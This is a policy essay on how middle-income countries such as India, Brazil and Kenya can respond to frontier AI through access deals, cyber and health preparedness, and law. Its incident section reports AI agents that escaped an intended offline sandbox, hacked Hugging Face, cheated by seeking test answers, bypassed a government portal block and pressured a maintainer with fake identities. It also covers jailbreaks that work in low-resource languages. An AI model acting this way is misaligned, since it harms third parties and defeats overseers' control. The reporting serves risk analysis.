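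A limit on training compute is easier to measure, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty based on one. But the level of the limit determines who can catch up. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would leave Indian and Brazilian developers unrestricted for some years and bind almost nobody except the leaders, who would call it a rule written against them. Lowering it to 10<sup>24</sup> would be safer but would also stop India from pursuing its larger ambitions.

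Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers without permission, is a more promising candidate for a ban. No middle-income country's development plan depends on it, and a ban would apply to every developer equally. Outsiders would still need access to American and Chinese models to test whether the models could copy themselves this way.

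## The case for securing access instead

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, believes that countries without a frontier developer cannot steer frontier AI development. He wants them to secure access to the best systems, use those systems well and prepare for the damage they may do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* starts from the same premise, that middle powers do not control whether and how others build AI. But it points out that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies, and so "something to transform".

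Leicht is writing for people who already worry about catastrophic risk. He thinks they are misdirecting their money and credibility.

### Why Leicht thinks the leverage is gone

The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt to use access to a large market to impose safety conditions, and Leicht thinks it is going badly. The usual hope is that a developer that wants to sell in such a market will have to change how it trains its model for everyone, because making a separate model for one market is impractical. But the EU has delayed enforcement several times, and the Act reflects what people believed about AI in 2023. Leicht thinks better of its code of practice for general-purpose models, but he expects developers to ask the US government to help them avoid any requirement that becomes a real burden. That leaves the transparency duties, and he doubts they add enough to California's Senate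 Bill 53 to justify the effort.

He expects even less from the UN, because it has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

He also thinks foreign pressure will weaken over time. It works best when few politicians are paying attention and mid-level officials can agree on technical rules that companies then get used to. AI is now too prominent for that. The US government closely watches foreign attempts to compel its technology companies, and Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome foreign regulation either.

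Leicht's argument explains well why a coalition would struggle to stop the race, but it is less convincing about small requests. Officials might still quietly agree on a technical rule, such as a duty to warn a country when an agent enters its computers. Leicht's evidence is also mostly European, and he wrote in January 2026, before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr take the opposite view, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want India, Brazil, South Africa and others to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

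### What pressing for leverage costs

Leicht thinks that trying to constrain the United States from outside does harm even when it fails. American safety advocates now have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules. Announcing the aim also made it harder to pass treaties that might have constrained the United States as a side effect.

At home, AI safety advocates ask their government to use its limited influence over Washington to seek a benefit for the whole world. Some have also been reluctant to support new computing centres in Europe because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race. A minister who hears this will reasonably wonder whose side they are on, and may stop listening to their warnings about cyberattacks.

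Leicht would have them work on how AI arrives in their own countries:

- **Misuse.** Governments that cannot regulate the models have to pay for defences instead. He wants them to speed up protective technologies in particular, and sees an opening in countries that are already rearming.
- **Lost income.** If American AI replaces local workers, the US government can tax the companies that gain. A middle power mostly can't.
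- **War.** Uneven access to a powerful technology could tempt one country to attack while it is ahead, or its neighbour to attack before it falls behind.

He accepts that this work may make governments less interested in safety regulation for a while. But he suggests that a country that has become strong by pursuing its own interests might one day influence frontier development after all.

### Buying a place near the frontier

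Forethought, a research organisation, lists three ways to secure access to frontier models. A country can host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use the models so widely that cutting it off would cost the AI companies a lot, or buy shares in the companies once they list on a stock market. The data centres also improve the companies' bargaining position with the US government.

These deals risk speeding up the race, because data centres give frontier developers more compute and shares give a government a financial reason to want those developers to go faster.

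The economist Cristina Caffarra raises a different objection in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She argues that supporters of access would have Europe concede almost anything to get it, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. Cheap power for foreign data centres would be even harder to defend in countries where many people still lack reliable electricity.

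Access can also come with political conditions. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that countries that align with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and regulations even when these conflict with what their own people want. An aligned government might therefore say less about frontier safety than it otherwise would.

Even a good access deal may not hold. In June 2026, the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. Afterwards, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, still called access deals the best option but concluded that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". He thinks middle powers can fully protect themselves only by building a frontier model. He has put the cost at around $500 billion over four years, roughly a thousand times the IndiaAI Mission's current annual budget. He doubts that anyone will pay that much, and building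 such a model would add another competitor to the race.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country should pay for access depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that two technical variables guide the decision: the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the size of the gap between the leading systems and models that are cheap or free to download.

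80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models, most of which anyone can download, score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. This gives a rough idea of the premium today. Even if the lag stays the same, the premium can grow if AI improves faster. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slow end of the UN panel's range, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can. If it doubles every four months, the fast end, the model can handle tasks about a third as long.

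The two variables give four scenarios. Winter-Levy and his co-authors define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The positions of the other three in this table, and the strategies beside them, are inferences from the scenarios' names and the two variables.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, and use it to keep access |
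| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a high tier, with a fallback in case it is withdrawn |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise firms and public services quickly, and strengthen defences |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adapt cheap models and spread them through the economy |

In Chokepoint World, more compute greatly improves performance. Leading companies keep their research secret and prevent distillation, in which rivals train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones. American export controls hold back China's chips, so its models fall further behind. The best systems also become much better at cyberattacks and military work, which gives Washington a reason to restrict them. Allied governments may get some access, but the public gets very little. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that some countries should look for a position in the supply chain,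 or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

Slower progress would leave more time to negotiate. If the gap stayed large, a country would want a contract that guaranteed its hospitals and cyber defenders the same models as their American counterparts. Access would hardly be worth paying for if the gap were small, and how well people used the models would matter instead. The Tony Blair Institute already expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from deploying and adapting models, often open ones.

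If progress were fast and the gap small, everyone, including criminals, would have very capable models. A small premium reduces dependence on Washington, but it also shortens the time between a dangerous capability appearing in a closed model and becoming free to download. A large premium lengthens that time but increases the dependence.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors give two pieces of advice meant to hold up across several scenarios. The first is to control a supply-chain chokepoint, which they say helps in almost all of the scenarios, especially those where AI most threatens a country's standing. The second is that, where the right choice is unclear, governments should keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The two pieces of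 advice are hard to combine, because a country that puts its money into one industry has less left for hedging.

### Where India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya fit

All countries would face the same scenario at any given time, so a country's place in the scheme depends on what it brings to each scenario. The paper distinguishes middle powers that are deeply involved in the frontier supply chain from those mainly exposed to AI's effects. The placings here are inferences from what each country makes, buys and plans.

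**India** is mostly exposed but has the most to bargain with. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes it as neither a direct rival at the frontier nor a passive customer. In *AI Geopolitics*, he sees it trying to become a very large user of AI, a testing ground for different applications and a convener for the Global South. Its market, engineers and membership of Pax Silica should help it under Tiered Access, but less in Chokepoint World, because frontier developers could manage without any of them for a while. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), which draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, argues that building everything at home is not realistic.

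**Brazil** can offer data centres renewable electricity, but many other places have electricity too. It would do best if the premium were small, because open models would then let it write its own rules without much fear of losing its suppliers.

Indonesia has a large market and a lot of nickel, which gives it more influence over battery makers than over AI companies. It would also prefer a small premium.

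**Kenya** has the least to trade. Adopt for Advantage would suit it best and Chokepoint World worst, though it could get better terms by buying access jointly with its neighbours.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that middle powers pool their resources and threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricts access to American ones. The threat is credible only when open-weight models are nearly as good as the American models, which is also when losing access would do little harm. In Chokepoint World, an Indian bank that switched would probably hurt itself more than its supplier.

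### Preparing for shocks

A country can prepare for shocks in any of the four scenarios without permission from Washington or Beijing. Preparation can limit the damage from a dangerous model, though it doesn't make one less likely to appear.

For cyber defence, a ministry would start by finding out what software its hospitals, banks and power companies run and how quickly they install fixes. It could then set deadlines for urgent fixes, keep critical control systems off the public internet, and make operators store backups offline and practise restoring from them. Speed matters because 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber skills, within months. If that model is open-weight, attackers everywhere will be able to use it, and hospitals that update their systems only once a year will be highly vulnerable.

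Early access to frontier AI would help middle-income countries find software flaws sooner. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. A Kenyan bank without access has to wait for others to find flaws in the software it uses. Small countries can make up some of this disadvantage by warning each other, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

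Health surveillance would be the equivalent for biological misuse. Laboratories would regularly sequence samples from sewage and from patients with unexplained severe illness. They would need to look for unfamiliar genetic material, because tests for known germs might miss an engineered one. If cases double every five days, a warning fifteen days earlier means an eighth as many cases when the response begins. The same laboratories would also catch natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted even if AI added little to the danger.

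When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries imposed travel bans on southern Africa. A government that expects the same treatment has a reason to report late. Rich countries could change that by agreeing in advance to compensate any country that raises the alarm.

Continuity plans deal with the loss of a model. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports or soy supply chain on foreign AI platforms. In a diplomatic or corporate dispute it could lose updates or services, with effects from port logistics to food exports. A government could prepare by:

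1. listing the public services that depend on a foreign model, and how long each could run without it
2. keeping an open-weight model, and enough chips to run it, in the country
3. switching to that model for a day each year to see what breaks
4. keeping staff who can do the most urgent work by hand

A model from last year is probably good enough for a port, but it may not be for a bank under attack by a newer model, so the bank would also want a second supplier. Local hosting isn't completely safe either. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which is a good reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

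### Can deployment be separated from development?

Leicht's strategy takes the model as given and focuses on what happens after it arrives, but the people deploying it need to know how it behaves and what its developer has changed. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, argues that armed forces that import AI also import a foreign team's design assumptions, training data and operating limits. Civilian buyers have the same problem. A hospital, for example, cannot write a sensible rule about when doctors should overrule a model if nobody will tell it where the model fails.

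A contract for access could solve part of this. The buyer could ask for test results, notice before the model changes, and reports of serious incidents anywhere in the world. These are terms of sale and don't require Washington to accept foreign regulation, so Leicht's objections may not apply to them. They would also give the buyer evidence about the dangers of frontier models.

A Nigerian commentator who agrees with much of Leicht's essay found that talk of existential risk sounded abstract and Western to Nigerian officials, while they immediately recognised the fear of a second economic colonisation through lost jobs and extracted data. But he doesn't think governments have to choose between national interest and reducing catastrophic risk, because an official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international talks. He adds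 that Leicht's advice suits countries such as Canada and Britain, which already have institutions that can carry out a strategy, whereas Nigeria first has to gain a place in the talks where others make the rules.

The hardest problem for the access strategy is that a frontier developer could lose control of a system that nobody can stop. Good terms with the developer would not protect a country from that. Wide adoption could make things worse, because a hidden fault in one model would affect every hospital, bank and ministry that relied on it. Backups and manual procedures would help with a temporary failure, but not with a permanent loss of human control.

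Leicht could reply that Kenya can't prevent such a disaster anyway, so it should focus its effort where it can make a difference. This argument is reasonable if Kenya has almost no influence and pressing for safety uses up goodwill it needs for other things. It is less persuasive for India, which has more influence and could ask for safety terms when it negotiates for access.

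## Do frontier risks reach these countries?

How much effort India or Kenya should put into frontier safety depends partly on how exposed each country is to frontier risks. Some people think catastrophic AI risk mainly concerns rich countries, which have most of the laboratories and the most valuable targets. Others think poorer countries would suffer more because they have fewer resources for recovery. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a hazard can arise in one country, cause harm in another and be hardest to recover from in a third. Nearly all of the hazard arises where developers and their evaluators work, mainly in the United States and China. The incidents of 2026 are the first good evidence of where the harm occurs.

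### The agent incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced, and meant to keep them off the internet. The models reached it anyway, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

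No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the marking system required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

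OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents break the rules by accessing the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The account of the earlier weeks therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

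In a smaller incident on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the incident may still be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

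The Australian government had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI did not tell it until 10 September, 84 days later. Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, and its prime minister could complain directly to Sam Altman. Without these advantages, Kenya could hardly expect to be told sooner.

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it.

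Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also tested the models in a configuration that the public cannot get. It found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to someone's vigilance.

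None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and most of the known victims were in rich countries. The main exception is India, where CERT-In disclosed in October that agents under evaluation had entered the live systems of Indian organisations.

The lack of known victims in Kenya or Indonesia is only weak evidence that there were none. Outsiders learned of the Australian and Indian cases because developers reviewed their own records. A Nairobi firm that didn't notice an intruder would also depend on a developer to find the traces and tell somebody. Agents may well have visited fewer Kenyan systems, since most of the questions they were trying to answer were about other places, but nobody outside the companies can check.

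### How a cyber disaster would spread

An attack could reach Jakarta or Nairobi even if no one targeted either city, because banks, hospitals and power companies around the world run much of the same software. Some of the agents' targets were part of this shared software. Mithun MK, who wants India to press for a pause, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

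Mafinyani (2026) applies this worry to South Africa in *The code that hacks itself*. Banks there rely on many of the same suppliers and code libraries, and some still process payments on decades-old systems. An attacker with a strong model could use a single flaw in a shared component to hit many banks within hours, making them all fail together. His figures for what Claude Mythos can do are hard to verify, but his argument about shared software doesn't depend on them.

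Brazil has already had a small version of this problem, apparently without a frontier model. Criminals broke into a technology supplier and stole the keys to a client's digital certificate. The certificate was no longer in use but still valid, so they could send fraudulent payment messages that looked genuine. The central bank then found a similar risk at other institutions, temporarily limited some operations and had certificates replaced.

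A frontier model would mainly make such weaknesses quicker to find. Piyush Dalmia of the consultancy McKinsey said that a flaw that might once have taken two months to discover could now be found in two hours, according to Financial Express' *Review cyber risks in 2 months*. His figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, countries whose institutions install fixes slowly are most at risk.

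### How regulators responded to Mythos

India's financial authorities reacted to Mythos within weeks. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met bank chiefs on 23 April 2026. Three days later, CERT-In told organisations to assume attackers could exploit any newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software "within hours, not weeks", according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In outlines safeguards for Indian orgs, MSMEs*. On 27 April the Reserve Bank of India asked banks to review their defences and report to their boards within two months. Pralay Mondal, the head of CSB Bank, a private bank, called the danger "a systemic risk".

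By June the Reserve Bank wanted a gap assessment approved by each bank's board and a plan with deadlines, Kawale and Panda report in *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps* (2026). Financial technology firms had asked to try Mythos under controlled conditions and were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. CERT-In later gained access to Mythos and began testing it in an isolated environment with limited data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

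Swaminathan J, the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, said on 5 June that the bank was "fully prepared" for threats of this kind (Varier (2026), in *RBI issues advisory to regulated entities for Mythos-related cyber threats*). This was optimistic, because banks still had weeks to finish finding their gaps, and in late November financial firms were competing for security chiefs amid a shortage of skilled people (Business Standard (2026), in *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush*).

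Brazil's central bank is just as worried about cyberattacks but says less about frontier AI. Its director of supervision, Ailton de Aquino Santos, said in November that he could hardly sleep because of cyberattacks, but he did not mention AI. In the bank's August survey of financial institutions, 12% named operational risk, which includes cyberattacks, as the main threat to financial stability, up from 8% in February. Respondents partly blamed advances in AI for more frequent and sophisticated attacks.

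South Africa's Reserve Bank governor, Lesetja Kganyago, warned that a major cyberattack on a financial institution or payment system could set off the next global financial crisis. An outside specialist, Anna Collard, rather than Kganyago, connected the warning with AI (Voice of the Cape, *SARB Governor warns major cyberattack could trigger global financial crisis*). The country's bank supervisor has issued new standards on cyber resilience and run its first national survey of AI use in finance (Malinga, 2026, *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus*). In December, regulators asked for comments on whether financial firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*).

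So financial regulators in these countries treat serious cyber risk as their own problem. It is harder to tell what their governments think about biological weapons or loss of control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that policymakers with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that people cannot control. Most of its examples come from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the UAE. It wrongly counts Brazil among the countries that have passed AI laws. It also says that India and much of the Global South see AI governance mainly as a question of access.

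### Who could recover

The International Telecommunication Union's 2024 cybersecurity index puts several middle-income countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Kenya, in its top tier, alongside the United States and Britain. But the index mostly measures national commitments such as laws, agencies and training programmes, so a high score doesn't show whether a hospital in Mombasa, for example, has installed last month's security updates.

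Brazil's central bank came closer to measuring that in the first half of 2026, when it surveyed 1,365 financial institutions. Only 42% regularly assess the cyber risk of each supplier, and about 35% do not protect their most powerful accounts with a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The institutions reported on themselves, so the true figures may be worse (Folha de Pernambuco's *Incidentes cibernéticos no sistema financeiro batem recorde* (2026)).

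Rich countries have similar weaknesses. Australia's financial regulator found that most banks were struggling to keep their security practices up with AI and that many boards still lacked the technical knowledge to question their managers, according to The Indian Express' *Australian banks warned frontier AI could create larger, faster cyber attacks*. Rich and middle-income countries are more likely to differ in how well they recover from an attack. A large bank with a big technology budget can hire emergency help, rebuild its systems and absorb the loss, while a small one may not survive. Aquino Santos said he did not believe an operational failure could destroy an institution until he had to liquidate one that had lost heavily in a cyberattack (Diario de Pernambuco's *O que tira o meu sono é o risco cibernético* (2026)). If many institutions failed together, the state would have to step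 in, and a government that already pays high interest on its debt would be less able to afford it.

The gap between rich and middle-income countries is easier to see for biological misuse. The 2021 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico scored between about 38 and 57 out of 100, while the United States came first with 76. A high score does not guarantee protection, since more than a million people in the United States died of Covid-19. Access to vaccines and treatment may matter as much as preparedness. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in Africa were fully vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with more than six in ten in high-income countries.

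An engineered germ released in Europe would reach Lagos by air within days, but the vaccine might take a year longer to arrive. India would be better placed than Nigeria because it has one of the world's largest vaccine industries. There is therefore good reason to expect middle-income countries to bear more of the harm from a severe pandemic that humanity survived.

Nobody could recover from a permanent loss of control over AI, so a country's income and preparedness would make no difference to the outcome. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would have far more lives at stake than the United States.

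### Do safeguards weaken in other languages?

The models these countries import may also be less safe in the languages their people speak. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages, put them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and about 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of several languages with little training data.

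Developers have had three years to close that gap, so a frontier model of late 2026 may fail less often. In 2025 Kenya, Singapore and other members of the international network of safety institutes tested two newer open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to get past safeguards.

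How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the automated judges that marked the answers also varied, which is a problem for any country hoping to test cheaply without fluent speakers. The exercise is good evidence that safeguards are uneven, but weak evidence about catastrophic misuse, because it did not cover biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

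A weak safeguard in Zulu weakens protection everywhere, not only in South Africa, because an attacker in any country can use a translation tool to exploit it. The effect on ordinary users is more local. A teenager in Durban who asks about self-harm in Zulu might get an answer that the model would refuse to give in English.

### Certain harms and scarce officials

One argument against spending much time on frontier risk is that other harms are already happening. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Brazilian institutions had reported 99 cyber incidents to the central bank by September 2026, and 68 of them were fraud. The 99 incidents were already 30% more than in all of 2025, although better detection explains part of the rise.

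People in middle-income countries worry about AI, but the available polling shows little about which dangers they have in mind. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, much like Americans, Italians and Australians, while only 16% of South Koreans were. Somebody who fears for her job and somebody who fears extinction would choose the same answer, so a minister can't cite this survey as evidence that the public wants action on catastrophic risk.

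The strongest part of the objection is that officials have limited time. A ministry with a dozen people who understand AI cannot investigate deepfakes, draft rules for hiring software, train judges and study loss of control all at once. Fraud victims can already complain to their members of parliament, unlike the victims of a future catastrophe. If the catastrophe never happens, the time officials spent on it will have helped nobody.

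A rough calculation can help a government decide how much attention an unlikely attack deserves. Researchers put the cost of the 2022 cyberattack on Costa Rica at 2.4% of output. If frontier AI added a 1% chance each year of an equally damaging attack on a country with an annual output of $100 billion, the expected loss would be $24 million a year. A programme that cut the risk by a quarter would be worth $6 million a year, which is enough to pay for a small testing institute but not to justify neglecting fraud. The 1% is an invented figure, and if the true chance were 0.1%, the programme would be worth a tenth as much. The calculation also leaves out disasters far worse than Costa Rica's, and most of the disagreement is about those.

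Much of the work would help with both present and future harms. Some of Brazil's fraudsters got in with stolen staff passwords or through a supplier. The agents and criminals CERT-In warned about in October also exploited old, well-known gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). A bank that checks its suppliers and adds a second login step reduces both risks, and its regulator can require these measures without having a view on superintelligence.

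Some present harms also stem from what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people may generate the images wherever the model is available. Requiring developers to test for such abilities before release could also cover help with weapons. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, however, prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as they address what the system can do. Authorities enforcing a prohibition on use have to wait until somebody has done harm. That delay is tolerable for a single fraud, but an engineered pandemic has to be prevented.

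Work on loss of control and weapons testing competes most sharply for officials' time, because it does little for today's victims of fraud. A poor country can reasonably leave most of this work to better-funded institutes, but it would still need someone to respond when a developer reports that its AI agents have been inside the country's systems.

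## Can their laws and markets influence frontier developers?

Being at risk from frontier AI does not give a country power over the companies that develop it. Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer have almost no power over these companies, while LaForge and Orr think such countries could use their combined markets to demand tests and audits. It is hard to know what governments might achieve, though the laws they have passed so far can be checked.

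### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills in nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. They looked for duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, requirements to test or verify AI, and prohibitions (with any means of detecting a breach). When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

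By 30 July 2026, the twenty jurisdictions had 382 such provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of them (22%) were binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding provisions, with 26 and 18 respectively. About half the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Governments rarely require testing. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding. Two of these set up institutions without requiring any tests. Another covers assessments that the European Commission's AI Office carries out itself, and a fourth requires Brazilian courts to audit their own AI. Only the last two, one from the EU and one from South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

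The paper contradicts itself about Korea. The abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the section on evaluation counts article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty. The Act's wording probably explains the confusion. Article 30 tells companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category based on how people use it, to make an effort to get it verified and certified beforehand, which is much weaker than requiring them to test it. A separate article does require companies to assess and reduce the risks of the largest models, but only the EU clearly requires developers to test.

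The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and the model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have extra duties in the EU but not in Korea.

Few provisions deal with the most extreme dangers. Eleven of the risk-assessment provisions cover loss of control, and eleven cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All but one of those that apply before release are European. The exception, which covers weapons, is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. Of the 127 prohibitions, only one concerns these weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capability. More prohibitions concern loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of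 those are in documents from the United Arab Emirates, most of which are advisory.

None of the prohibitions takes effect at a stated level of capability. Tests of whether people can stop a system appear four times, three of them in a New South Wales framework for government agencies. Schwab and colleagues find the fourth in India's 2025 Guidelines, although the Guidelines don't set a test that a system has to pass.

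These counts are useful but rough. The study is a working paper, and its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus to help extract four-fifths of the 587 records, which include the absences. They checked each record against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. They left out defence and national security, where governments might well have rules on weapons and might not publish them. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so it isn't surprising that EU law covers them best. They recorded what the texts require, but not whether anyone complies. The sample excludes Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Vietnam.

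### The six middle-income countries in the sample

| Country | Binding provisions in force | Rules that would reach a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18, on crime, courts and elections | Bill PL 2338/2023, still in Congress |
| India | Rules for online platforms | Voluntary guidance only |
| Kenya | None | A bill that a Senate committee wants to drop |
| Nigeria | None | A bill, not enacted by 30 July |
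| Peru | A criminal statute | None |
| South Africa | None | None |

None of the six countries has a law in force that requires developers to assess, test or report on a model. Their binding rules mostly apply to people and organisations the state already supervises. Brazilian courts must report serious problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours. Indian platforms that ignore the rules can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, counts two Peruvian AI laws and seventeen bills, but reports analysts' warnings that Peru lacks the oversight to enforce them.

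The Brazilian, Kenyan and Nigerian bills are much more ambitious than the enacted laws, while Japan and Singapore, which have more developed AI industries, prefer voluntary guidance. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries become less ambitious as their industries grow, but they can't tell from their data. It is also easier to put strict requirements in a bill that has not yet faced a vote.

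Companies sometimes follow government guidance as if it were law. Japan has no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government is an important customer, and suppliers want to keep its business. India's central bank has similar authority over the banks it licenses, so they took its requests about Mythos seriously, but it has no such relationship with Anthropic, the developer of Mythos.

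Most of what the twenty jurisdictions have written is about how people deploy AI, as Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues therefore treat it as a different approach to governance rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. Their data show that middle-income countries have barely tried to bind frontier developers, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if these countries did try.

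### Does a rule in one market change the model everywhere?

The hope that laws and markets can influence frontier developers comes from legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect". As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises it, companies that face high compliance costs and the risk of exclusion from the EU's large market often adopt European rules even where no law requires them to. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to happen with AI. They thought large American companies with systems that the EU calls high-risk were especially likely to change their products elsewhere too.

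Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* that people use the phrase "Brussels effect" loosely, to mean either that a law applies abroad by its own terms or that foreign companies and governments copy it for their own reasons. The AI Act does apply abroad. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers models whose output people use in the EU. Brazil or India could easily write the same clause, but it is much less certain that a developer would then change its model for users worldwide.

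Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments about whether these countries' laws and markets can influence frontier developers. Christoph, in an essay on the AI Act, argues that companies can vary their AI compliance by country. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and running a weaker parallel system elsewhere made no economic sense. With AI, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and Kenyan customers the minimum. This costs little because the developer has already paid to train the model, which is the expensive part.

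Iradukunda, writing for the Kenyan research programme ILINA, replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that a developer that signs the code will follow it worldwide, because making a separate version for each market would be too expensive. Christoph partly agrees, accepting that rules could shape frontier models if regulators specify them early enough.

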